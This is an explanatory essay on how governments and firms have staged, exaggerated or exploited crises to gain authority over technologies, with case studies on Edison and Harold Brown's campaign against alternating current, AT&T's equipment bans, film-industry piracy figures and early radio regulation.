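# Manufactured and exaggerated crises as a route to power over technology

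## What counts as a manufactured or amplified crisis, and why does it bring power?

A manufactured crisis is an emergency that someone staged, caused or knowingly allowed to happen in order to gain from it. An amplified crisis is a real event or danger whose size, certainty or urgency someone overstates. Officials have gained legal authority over new technologies in both ways. Firms have also tried to use crises to get a rival's product restricted, as Thomas Edison did in the 1880s with a campaign against alternating current. This matters now because legislators are writing incident-reporting rules and emergency shutdown powers for artificial intelligence (AI), which will determine who gains authority when someone announces that an AI system has become dangerous. Some of those warnings will be true, and a government that dismisses them can do as much harm as one that grants power in response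 to false warnings.

Opportunistic use needs no falsehood at all. It means using a real, accurately described emergency to obtain power that the emergency does not require. To keep it apart from the other two, suppose that a transport ministry wants the power to license driverless buses:

- Manufactured crisis: the ministry's inspectors find a brake fault, keep quiet until a bus crashes, and then ask for the licensing power.
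- Amplified crisis: a bus scrapes a parked car, and the minister tells parliament that the whole fleet could fail at any moment.
- Opportunistic use: a flood closes the city, and the ministry, describing the flood accurately, slips bus licensing into the emergency decree.

A leader can use a crisis opportunistically without having to invent or exaggerate it. Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, shortly before a hurricane struck. In the introduction to *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024) write that he used the storm as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and that the autocracy lasted for decades.

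Real cases are often less clear than the bus examples, and more than one description can fit. For instance, an official can exaggerate a real accident and also quietly add an unrelated power to the response.

### What a case has to establish

It is easy to suspect someone of manufacturing or exaggerating a crisis to gain power, so an accuser has to show five facts: what the claimant said, what was true, what the claimant knew at the time, what authority the claimant sought, and what authority the claimant obtained. The last two are both needed because many people exaggerate and gain nothing, while others receive powers they never asked for.

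*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) presents the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 as a warning for internet policy. The case did not concern a new technology, but investigators have documented it unusually well. The Bush administration claimed that Iraq was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, citing uranium from Niger and aluminium tubes supposedly bought for enrichment centrifuges. Both pieces of evidence proved unfounded. The Central Intelligence Agency had already looked into the Niger story and concluded that it was false, and technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes did not suit enrichment and were probably for artillery rockets. The administration still won the public and congressional support it wanted for a war.

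Even a record that one agency doubted a claim does not show what a particular vice president believed at the time. Intent is often the hardest fact to prove, and scholars disagree about what to presume when proof is missing. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a study of public scares, think that many of the people who raise alarms, "perhaps most", more or less believe them. Such people move in circles where everyone else seems to believe the same thing. Their example is an anti-nuclear activist whose friends are all anti-nuclear activists.

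By contrast, a Cato Institute chapter on American defence politics argues that national errors about threats come mainly from leaders deliberately misleading the public, and that analysts are too quick to blame honest misperception. One reason it gives is that this explanation flatters analysts, who can then offer to correct the misperception. Another is that dishonesty is hidden, so scholars have less of it to study. The chapter still accepts that some new politicians, having grown up amid inflated threats, repeat them because they are convinced, while others do so because it is safe.

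The disagreement extends to definitions. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, whose wording Brito and Watkins adopt, call it an "attempt by elites", which makes intent part of the definition. Under the Cato Institute chapter's definition, the speech need only give an exaggerated sense of danger. The second definition is easier to use, since an outsider can check it without knowing the speaker's intent. It also covers exaggeration that contains no false statements. In the chapter's example, a speaker warns someone on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, citing true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies but leaving out how unlikely this worst case is.

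The evidence needed depends on the accusation. To show that someone amplified a crisis, it is enough to show a gap between their claim and the truth. Showing that they lied requires evidence of what they knew, and showing that they manufactured the crisis also requires evidence of purpose, because people can cause accidents, or fail to stop them, through incompetence.

Opportunistic use calls for a different comparison, between the authority obtained and the authority the emergency required. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) borrows a scheme from the study of argumentation in which a fear appeal has three parts: a frightening situation, a conditional ("if we allow this, that will follow") and a conclusion that we must not allow it. One can dispute the first two on the evidence. But even a real danger does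 not by itself justify the particular power proposed as the remedy, because a milder measure might deal with it. Thierer's example is violent video games, where parents can screen what children see without a general ban.

### Why an emergency enlarges authority

An emergency power is legal authority that an official may use only during a declared or certified emergency, with fewer checks than usual. Such powers are attractive in the American system because it spreads power among branches, committees, agencies and private groups, any of which can stall a proposal. A sense of crisis overcomes the stalling. The Cato Institute chapter uses the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's comparison of democratic politics to a street fight in front of a crowd. The losing fighter has a reason to draw the crowd in, and shouting about danger is one way to do it. The chapter adds that alarmism "rarely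 works" and that failure tends to produce louder shouting. This weakens any theory that a clever official can gain power at will.

When a crisis does bring power, that power may outlast it. In an entry for Econlib, the political economist Robert Higgs, who wrote *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), argues that government grows quickly in a war or a depression and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, which he calls a ratchet effect. Some of the growth remains in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Ideas also change. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war, and in the Employment Act of 1946 the federal government took on the continuing management of the economy.

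The spending figures in the same entry partly support Higgs. British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of national output in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920, two years after the war ended, while in neutral Sweden it rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. Yet by 1996 Sweden, which fought in neither world war, had the highest figure of all, 64.1 percent. Crises are evidently not the only cause of government growth, and Higgs also credits industrialisation, ideology and wider voting rights. Higgs points out that spending is also a poor measure of legal authority; a licensing power, for example, costs almost nothing to keep in force.

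Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) test the ratchet more directly in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*. They measured how quickly countries regained their earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share did so very rapidly. The return took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, and in some countries it may never have happened in practice. The ratchet is therefore a tendency, and its strength depends a good deal on the rules a country wrote beforehand.

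Higgs explains why power outlasts a crisis, but not how a doubtful alarm grows large enough to produce one. Kuran and Sunstein's explanation starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose a few people say a chemical is dangerous. Others, who know little about it, take the first group's apparent belief as evidence. Still others keep their doubts quiet because doubting in public has begun to look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely and people repeat the claim more. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and people who set out to start one "availability entrepreneurs". Such people may work in business, the press, campaign groups or government.

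Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump, where they think the alarm of the late 1970s went beyond the scientific evidence. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. Early on, she can talk to neighbours who agree with her and finds sceptical articles in the newspaper. Each week she meets fewer doubters and reads fewer sceptical articles, until she wonders what she has missed and joins in the alarm. Meanwhile, some newspapers were reporting dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level that the federal environmental agency considered safe, and readers remember a number like that even when they try to discount it.

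Their account also shows how such an alarm turns into authority. An interest group gives material to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies. Journalists report on the hearings, citizens write in, and Congress passes a law. The law then gives the group more opportunities to raise alarms.

All of this can happen even when the danger is real. Kuran and Sunstein say such campaigns often do good by rousing people about neglected problems, and they add in a footnote that the same social pressure can suppress concern about very serious dangers. Reassurance can cascade in the same way as alarm. The speed and unanimity of a scare are therefore very weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

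The response to a danger also depends on who pays for it and who benefits. The Cato Institute chapter draws on the economist Mancur Olson's point that small groups with a lot at stake organise, and large groups with a little at stake do not. If the response brings concentrated benefits to an agency and its contractors and spreads the cost thinly over taxpayers, it will probably be expensive and aggressive. If a few bear the costs and the benefits are spread thinly, there may be hardly any response. Where both are concentrated, both sides organise and the public hears a more balanced argument. A rule about a technology usually places a heavy burden on the firms that make it, so by this reasoning an agency that exaggerates a technological danger should face organised opponents.

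It will meet fewer of them if some firms in the industry expect to gain. The economist Bruce Yandle named this situation "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article, written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection and competition agency. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he calls the idea "crude". According to a book review from the Independent Institute, Baptists supported bans on the sale of alcohol because they thought drinking was evil, and bootleggers gained from the same bans because their illegal trade became more profitable. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, while the bootleggers have a financial reason to want the rule kept. The podcast page for the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* says the theory holds that a regulation needs both groups to emerge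 and endure.

The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who served in several American administrations, calls the pattern universal, and finds that the moral arguments that win vary a great deal from one administration to the next. "Universal" is probably too strong, since one person's career is thin evidence for it. The theory is more useful as a prompt to ask who profits from a proposed rule. It applies to amplified crises because an alarm attracts Baptists quickly, and a firm that hopes to shut out rivals can then back them without inventing anything. If the firm succeeds, the result is regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it governs. The Baptists may still be right, though, because a good safety rule can also enrich somebody.

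All of these mechanisms carry a false claim further when outsiders cannot check it, which is usually the case with security threats. Few private bodies can afford to watch foreign missile sites, so most of what the public knows about such threats comes from the government or from analysts tied to it. Brito and Watkins describe how, on 8 September 2002, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about Iraq's aluminium tubes that relied entirely on anonymous administration sources. That same day Vice President Dick Cheney went on television, declined to discuss specific intelligence sources, and cited the *Times*. The administration was in effect quoting itself, but the newspaper's name made the claim sound confirmed. The reporters later mentioned that some government experts disagreed, but set the dissent aside on the word of "other, more senior, officials". Because the evidence was secret,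 readers could not judge which experts were right. A company has a similar advantage when only it holds the test results for its product.

Brito, Watkins and Thierer wrote from the Mercatus Center, and other parts of this body of theory come from the Cato Institute and the Independent Institute. All three institutions favour limited government, which is a reason to read the theory with caution. It covers many false alarms that led to regulation but far fewer true alarms that nobody heeded.

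### When governments declare emergencies

Stories about Trujillo and Iraq show that leaders can exploit a crisis, but they don't show how regularly leaders do so. The best evidence on that is a series of cross-country studies by Bjørnskov and Voigt. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) describes the index they rely on, which scores the emergency powers in each country's constitution from 0 to 1. Half of the score measures how easy an emergency is to declare, based on how many actors must take part, how many must consent, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other half measures what the government gains, based on whether it may suspend rights, dissolve parliament, and censor the media or seize property. The average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011, and about nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions.

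Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes, so leaving emergency powers out of a constitution does not keep a government from claiming them. Governments whose constitutions made it easy to declare an emergency did so more often over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis.

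The pandemic was close to a natural experiment, because one virus reached almost every country within months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over it. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tested whether public health or political advantage better predicted a declaration. They followed 158 countries day by day, dropping each one once it had declared, for a total of 9,665 country-days. The powers that a government stood to gain were a strong predictor. The ease of declaring and the number of hospital beds were not, although many governments had said their measures were needed to protect hospitals. Countries with a stronger rule of law and a freer press were less likely to declare.

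Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved as "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but in their own estimates the number of recorded infections also predicted declarations, and that result was statistically solid. The simple shares of governments that declared an emergency also fit the conclusion only partly. Among democracies whose governments had little power to rule by decree, 79 percent declared an emergency whether the constitution offered them many extra powers or few. Among autocracies with similarly weak decree powers, the share rose from 18 percent where an emergency offered few extra powers to 57 percent where it offered many. Among autocracies with strong decree powers, it fell from 45 to 20 percent. The evidence suggests that governments responded both to the disease and to the powers an emergency would give them.

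Other scholars read the pandemic differently. David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele worried about "executive underreach", in which leaders such as Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump did too little. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argued that courts, legislatures and local governments had restrained national leaders quite well. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that some governments can do too little while others overreach, and that dozens of lawsuits against a government show how often it tried to overstep as well as how often judges stopped it.

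Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, found that natural disasters kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from as many as 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and controlled for the number of people each disaster affected. In their main estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in the emergency power a constitution grants is associated with roughly 16 percent more deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for enlarging their power, but this is a conjecture. The association is with what the constitution says. They found no separate effect of actually declaring an emergency, though one would expect an effect if governments were using disasters as a pretext.

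The decision to declare an emergency looks more political when the threat is terrorism. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More attacks made an emergency more likely, and an election year made it less likely, presumably because governments expected voters to dislike a declaration. Repression generally rose substantially once the emergency was in force.

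Some governments also break the emergency rules they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely to break the rules. That pattern reversed during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026). *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that increased risk may come from the turmoil that prompted the emergency and not from the emergency itself.

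None of these studies measures whether anyone staged or exaggerated a crisis. The disaster study leaves out years without a recorded disaster, partly so that fake emergencies cannot affect the result. Together, the studies suggest that when a real emergency arrives, the amount of power governments could gain influences whether they try to take it. This is evidence of opportunism by national governments. It is reasonable to infer that an agency seeking authority over one technology would behave the same way, but the studies do not show this directly.

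### What a false alarm pays

The incentive to raise a false alarm can be estimated as the yearly value of the authority gained, multiplied by the years the claimant keeps it, minus the penalty for exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. In an invented example, the authority is worth 10 units a year and lasts five years, and a claimant caught exaggerating loses 20 units, with a 50 percent chance of being caught. The expected gain is 50 minus 10, or 40 units. If the authority instead expires after six months and the chance of exposure rises to 80 percent, the expected result is 5 minus 16, a loss of 11 units.

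Two things changed between those cases, so it is worth moving them one at a time:

| Authority lasts | Chance of exposure | Value gained | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| 5 years | 80% | 50 | 16 | +34 |
| 6 months | 50% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 6 months | 80% | 5 | 16 | −11 |

The gain depends on the likelihood of exposure, the size of the penalty, and how long the power lasts. With these numbers, duration matters most. Better detection alone reduces the gain only from 40 to 34, and the penalty alone would have to rise from 20 to more than 100 to eliminate the gain from a five-year power. Other numbers would change the ranking, but duration generally matters because a long-lived power benefits the claimant every year, while the claimant is caught only once.

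The arithmetic assumes that the alarm succeeds, though most fail. It also assumes that the claimant keeps the authority even after exposure, which makes lying look better than it would be if a legislature took the power back. Finally, it assumes that the power ends after six months. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so it has no effect if the legislature renews the power every time, and Higgs's ratchet gives some reason to expect renewals.

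Claimants who believe their own alarm are harder to deter. Someone who is sincerely wrong sees almost no chance of exposure, so better detection and heavier penalties have little effect on them. A very heavy penalty may instead deter people whose warnings are true but uncertain, because they know they could be mistaken. Granting powers only for a short term doesn't discourage these warnings, and it limits the harm from a mistaken alarm whether or not anyone lied. The drawback is that when a real danger outlasts the term, the official has to make the case again.

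## How have firms exaggerated a danger to restrict a rival technology?

A firm that wants a rival's product banned has to persuade a city council, a regulator or a legislature to ban it, and danger to the public is one of the few arguments these bodies will accept from a competitor. Critics now accuse some AI companies of using this argument. It works better when it comes from someone who seems to have nothing to gain. Harold P. Brown, a self-employed electrical engineer in New York, played that role in the American electricity business of the 1880s.

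### Alternating current

Edison's companies sold direct current at low voltage, which is fairly safe to touch but needs thick copper wire and a power station close to the customer. In 1886 George Westinghouse's company began selling alternating current. Transformers can easily change the voltage of alternating current, so it could cross a city on thin wire at 1,000 volts and enter a house at a much lower voltage. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) cites Westinghouse's claim to have taken orders for 48,000 lights in October 1888 alone, when the Edison company was reporting sales of 44,000 a year.

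Overhead wires in New York really were killing people. In April 1888 a boy named Streiffer died after touching a loose telegraph wire on East Broadway, and by mid-May two men, Witte and Murray, had died on the Bowery and on Broadway. Brown named all three in his letter to the New York *Evening Post* of 5 June 1888. Much of the letter was sensible. The standard insulation wore away within months and gave almost no protection in rain (electricians called it "undertaker's wire"), and Brown wanted waterproof covering, automatic cut-offs and no more than fifty lamps on most circuits.

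However, the restrictions he proposed did not match his evidence. He blamed nearly all the deaths from arc lighting, the kind used in the streets, on an unsteady "pulsating" current that two of the leading systems produced, yet he would have allowed that current under strict conditions. His harshest rule was for alternating current, which he called "damnable" and wanted limited to 300 volts, though he named no one it had killed. Earlier in the letter he had warned lighting companies that some terrible accident would bring in laws which, "being framed by their enemies, will cripple or destroy their business," and he spent the next year and a half trying to get such a law passed.

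A 300-volt limit would have taken away the main advantage of alternating current. For the same power, distance and percentage loss in the wire, the copper needed varies with the inverse square of the voltage, so going from 1,000 volts to 300 takes (1,000 ÷ 300)², or about eleven times as much copper. In a circular of December 1888, Brown said the companies would need "about twice as much additional wire" as they already had, or about three times the original amount in total. By that reckoning, he understated how much copper his limit would require as well as overstating the danger.

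Engineers, some of them Westinghouse employees, told the city's Board of Electrical Control that Brown had no proof. Brown went to Edison, who lent him a laboratory, instruments and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July, in a lecture room at Columbia College, Brown gave a caged dog shocks of direct current up to 1,000 volts. The dog survived, and he then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. According to Moran's *The Strange Origin of the Electric Chair* (1990), Brown announced afterwards that alternating current was fit only for killing stray dogs, livestock and convicts. Critics objected that the first shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later Brown killed three more dogs with alternating current alone.

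At the same voltage, ordinary alternating current does disturb the heart and muscles more than direct current. But killing a dog with 330 volts is weak evidence of the risk in a house, where a transformer had already reduced the voltage. Brown replied that only a thin layer of cotton or silk separated the two circuits inside the transformer, and that lightning or damp could break it down. That is a fair engineering concern and a reason to build better transformers.

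Brown wanted the demonstration to bring about a law limiting alternating current to 300 volts. In his letter to Kennelly of 4 August 1888, he was certain that the previous day's work would get it through the legislature that autumn. Nobody from the alternating-current companies had come, so, he wrote, it was "just as well that there should have been no Edison man there." He also asked Kennelly to have the apparatus returned and to send the bill for a voltmeter, a gift to the college, to Frank Hastings, the secretary and treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company.

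### The executioner's current

New York made electricity its legal method of execution on 4 June 1888, the day before the date on Brown's letter to the *Evening Post*. A state commission had been studying methods of execution since 1886. Moran therefore probably goes too far in arguing that the electric chair came from one company's wish to discredit another. But Edison had recommended Westinghouse's machines to one of the commissioners in December 1887, and the law did not specify which kind of current to use.

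On 5 December 1888, Brown killed four calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory. Edison, reporters and members of the Medico-Legal Society watched. The society, a group of doctors and lawyers, was working out how the state would carry out electrical executions. In a letter to Kennelly the next day, Brown predicted that the state would choose alternating current, which would make "my fight against its use for house lighting a much easier one." The society recommended alternating current a week later.

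Brown made full use of the recommendation in the circular he sent out that month. He asked readers to help keep the "executioner's current" out of homes and streets, and claimed that leakage from its wires had caused more than fifteen deaths within a year. He was open about Edison's laboratory, and told readers that he had never met Edison before asking to borrow instruments. When Westinghouse accused him of working for Edison, Brown denied in a letter to the *New York Times* of 18 December 1888 that he was or ever had been employed by Edison or any Edison company. He also challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which each man would take shocks from the current he defended, but Westinghouse declined.

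Early in 1889 the city of Scranton, Pennsylvania, brought Brown in to check whether its arc lamps met their contract. He found that the local Brush company, a competitor of Edison's, was preparing to install alternating current, and he urged the city to prohibit it above a set voltage, almost certainly his usual 300 volts. (Transcripts of his letter give 200, 300 or 800.) The company attacked his competence. Brown wrote to Edison on 17 March 1889 asking for "a line or two" to show the mayor, so that he could "add Scranton to the list of cities which have shut out" the current. Edison sent a signed testimonial. The correspondence does not show whether Scranton passed such an ordinance.

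New York's prison officials then authorised Brown to supply the generators for executions, and he worked to make sure they were Westinghouse machines. He described his plan in a letter to Edison on 27 March 1889, saying he needed $5,000. The Thomson-Houston company, another rival of Westinghouse that was already discussing a merger with Edison's firm, would appear to be behind the project. One machine would undergo a public efficiency test, which Brown expected to "head off investors, and prick the bubble." The scheme would also help him get the Board of Health to cut off Westinghouse's kind of current on overhead wires across New York State. Brown told Edison that "a word from you will carry it through."

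That letter proves only that the $5,000 was requested, although later accounts say that the Edison company paid it. Brown's letter to Edison of 13 May 1889, from Edison's own files, shows that Edison helped him. "Thanks to your note to Mr. Johnson", Brown wrote, he had been able to arrange the matter and had "supplied the state with Westinghouse execution dynamos." Westinghouse had refused to sell to Brown, so Thomson-Houston passed three generators through a used-machine dealer in Boston, according to Moran.

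The same month, Brown sent Edison what reads like a form letter about the efficiency test. In it he reported that the state had bought three Westinghouse machines "after a long and thorough investigation." Brown had arranged the purchase he was citing as evidence, much as Vice President Cheney later cited a newspaper story that came from his own administration.

The Edison company helped in other ways the public could not see. In February 1889 Hastings sent Brown a list of Missouri's legislators and state officers and suggested that each get a pamphlet. In March Uriah Painter, an ally of the company in Washington, asked Edward Johnson, the company's president, to send Senator Leland Stanford a copy of an earlier warning about alternating current. The Senate was then starting to consider who should light the Capitol.

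The company was also involved in the first electric-chair case. Lawyers for William Kemmler, the first prisoner New York planned to electrocute, argued that the method was cruel. Kennelly wrote to Brown "at Mr. Edison's instance" with advice on how to answer the objection that the current would burn the prisoner, and Brown replied that he had followed it in that morning's testimony. In July the state's attorney general had Brown ask Samuel Insull, who worked for Edison, whether Edison and Kennelly would testify too. Edison did, and under cross-examination both he and Brown denied that money had anything to do with their support for using alternating current in executions. Westinghouse, for his part, was paying Kemmler's lawyers.

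### The stolen letters

On 25 August 1889 the New York *Sun* printed 45 letters that someone had taken from Brown's desk, including his appeals to Edison, the Missouri list and Kennelly's advice. The newspaper accused Brown of being the appointed agent of a conspiracy against Westinghouse and told the state to dismiss him. Hughes thinks Brown's reaction supports the letters' authenticity. Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief's conviction and remarked that some of the stolen papers had appeared in the *Sun*. He also complained to the district attorney, as the *New York Journal* reported in *His Desk Robbed* on 4 September.

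Brown had presented himself as an independent engineer, but the letters show that Edison's treasurer supplied his mailing list and a rival manufacturer obtained his generators. They are weaker evidence of what he believed, though he may well have been sincere about the danger. In the private letter of 13 May he told Edison, whom he had no need to frighten, that current leaked from alternating-current wires through damp insulation, and he called two recent deaths "frightful verifications" of this theory. If so, Brown was the Baptist in Yandle's terms, and the company was the bootlegger that benefited from his campaign.

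Edison's part is less certain. Moran describes him as "working behind the scenes". Hughes notes that Hastings arranged the December experiments through Kennelly to avoid troubling Edison, and that Edison neither planned nor supervised the tests on animals. But the Scranton testimonial and the note to Johnson show that by the spring of 1889 Edison was knowingly helping.

Brown's weakest claims were his numbers. At one point he blamed alternating current for thirty deaths. Westinghouse's agents investigated and found only one that alternating current might have caused. They had an interest in finding few, but a trade magazine, the *Electrical Engineer*, also investigated and could attribute at most two of the thirty to Westinghouse's installations.

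The exposure did Brown little harm. The state kept the generators, and a judge rejected Kemmler's appeal on 9 October. Two days later John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, and his body hung there burning for most of an hour. Reporters were soon asking Brown for his opinion again. On 14 October Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison to ask for an article on the danger within days, because by the following issue the public would "probably have forgotten much about the circumstances".

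On 16 October the *Sun*, which had exposed Brown seven weeks earlier, ran an item headed *Edison Predicted It*. It reported that the president of the Board of Health now agreed with Edison that the city should limit the strength of the current by ordinance. Brown wrote to Edison on 7 November 1889 that the board's experts had tested nine circuits after he complained and found voltage leaking from every one, 450 volts on average. He added that the department had recommended a limit of about 260 volts, and that alternating current had now claimed forty victims.

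Edison's article appeared in November as *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, which the website Tesla Universe reprints. He wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether, and that burying the wires, as the mayor wanted, would only make them more dangerous. He proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts, which would not have affected his own New York system because it never went above 220. To show how dangerous buried wires could be, he described a fault in his own company's 110-volt wires near Wall Street that had melted the paving stones.

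Westinghouse responded by proposing a restriction of his own. Houses would receive only current that a transformer had separated from the main lines, a rule that Edison's direct current could not have met. He argued that the rule would reduce fires.

Brown never got his 300-volt limit passed in New York, and similar bills narrowly failed in Ohio and Virginia. Edison appeared before the Virginia committee in February 1890, where opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen cities and towns with electricity used his system. The bills' failure fits Olson's point about organised interests, because the limits would have fallen heavily on companies able to fight them. New York City cut down overhead wires and pressed the companies to put them underground, which addressed the danger that had killed Streiffer and Feeks without restricting the type of current. In 1892 the Edison company merged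 with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating current. By 1917 more than 95 percent of the electrical energy generated in the United States was alternating current.

### AT&T and other people's equipment

Brown needed a legislature to act, but the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone service, could write its own prohibition. Its tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching any device that AT&T had not supplied. The tariff bound every customer as long as the FCC let it stand. AT&T, which also owned Western Electric, the maker of its telephones, argued that outside equipment could degrade the service, damage the network and injure its workers.

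The first product to test the rule was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the commission sided with AT&T, reasoning that the cup sometimes made the speaker harder to understand and so harmed the telephone service. The cup did muffle speech, but this affected only the two people on the call, and a caller could produce the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

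AT&T read the ruling narrowly and went on forbidding most other equipment. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator rested the handset in a cradle, and sound passed between the two systems without a wired connection. AT&T warned customers that using it broke the tariff. Carter brought an antitrust suit, the court referred the tariff question to the FCC, and in 1968 the commission found that the Carterfone did not materially harm the network. It struck down the blanket ban but let telephone companies exclude equipment that did cause harm.

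The companies responded with a new tariff that let customers connect their own equipment electrically, but only through a protective device that they had to rent from the telephone company.

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether that protection was necessary. The academy's panel partly supported AT&T in its 1970 report. It found that uncontrolled connection could harm the network and the people who worked on it through dangerous voltages on the line, signals strong enough to spill into other calls, electrically unbalanced lines, and errors in control signals such as those used for dialing. It accepted AT&T's protective devices as an adequate safeguard, but also accepted the alternative of setting technical standards and requiring certification that equipment met them.

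AT&T had therefore been right that some outside equipment could do damage, but wrong to treat all of it as a threat. A laboratory can test any device for each of the four faults, whoever made it. AT&T's position was also easier to hold sincerely than Brown's claim to independence, because its engineers were responsible for the whole network and were blamed for faults that began in a customer's home. But its preferred remedy meant that every competitor's customers had to keep paying AT&T.

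In 1975 the FCC adopted registration rules similar to the panel's second option. Once a manufacturer showed that its product met the limits, customers could plug it in directly. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the rules in court and lost in 1977, 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. Customers have since connected their own telephones, answering machines and modems without the widespread damage that AT&T had predicted.

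### Film studios and campus networks

In the 2000s the film studios were fighting file-sharing software, which lets people copy films directly from one another's computers. In 2005 their trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America, commissioned a study that attributed 44 percent of the studios' domestic piracy losses to college students. The association used the figure to press universities to police their networks, and to support a bill in the House of Representatives that would require them to do so.

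In January 2008 the association announced that the figure was wrong, blamed "human error," and put the correct share at about 15 percent. The bill was about campus networks, but the 15 percent also included students living off campus. Mark Luker of Educause, an association for technology in higher education, pointed out that only about a fifth of college students live on campus. If they download as much as other students do, campus networks account for a fifth of the 15 percent, or about 3 percent of the losses.

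The error was most likely honest. Nothing suggests that the association knew about it while quoting the number, and it made the correction public itself. Still, the figure had circulated for more than two years, and an organisation has little reason to recheck a number that helps its case.

The correction came about two weeks before the House voted, but it did not stop the provision. The Higher Education Opportunity Act, which became law in August 2008, requires colleges to certify that they have plans to combat illegal file sharing, including the use of technical deterrents. The studios did not get a ban on the software, but they got a legal requirement that universities had opposed.

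Some official estimates had even less support. In April 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined three widely quoted government figures for losses to counterfeiting and piracy and could not trace any of them to an underlying study. The best known, from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), put the cost to American businesses at $200 billion to $250 billion a year. FBI officials told the auditors they had no record of the data or method used to produce it.

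The auditors also could not tell how the film association's study had handled the substitution rate, the share of illegal copies that replace a sale. The result can depend on this assumption. If a hundred students download a film and ten of them would otherwise have bought a ticket, the studio has lost ten sales, but counting every download as a lost sale gives a hundred. The auditors still thought counterfeiting and piracy were a sizeable problem, but they objected to the totals because nobody could calculate a reliable figure for the whole economy from the available data.

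## Did US officials use disaster, war and disorder to take control of radio and telephones?

A company that exaggerates a danger still needs an official to act on it, but an official can ask for the new power directly and then hold it. Between 1912 and 1927, the American government began licensing radio stations, ran the country's telephones for a year, and set up a commission to decide who could broadcast. Each step followed a real emergency: a shipwreck, a war, and a breakdown of order on the airwaves. Historians still argue about the breakdown. The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, let it happen because he wanted a new law.

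### The Titanic and the amateurs

The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, and about 1,500 people died. For much of that day newspapers reported that everyone was safe and that the ship was under tow to Halifax. Many people blamed amateur radio operators for the false report, and for drowning out messages from the rescue ship Carpathia. Amateurs were easy to blame because they transmitted without licences on whatever wavelength they liked, and the Navy had complained for years that they interfered with its signals and sent fake orders and distress calls.

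The evidence against them in this case was thin. The usual explanation of the false report is that somebody combined two real messages, one asking whether the passengers were safe and one about a different ship that was towing an oil tanker to Halifax. A Senate committee investigated the disaster and could not find out who wrote the most notorious version, but that version was an ordinary land telegram to a congressman, signed with the name of the ship's owner, the White Star Line. The committee also faulted the Carpathia's radio operator, a Marconi company employee, for how he handled messages, and criticised the company for helping its operators sell their stories to the press.

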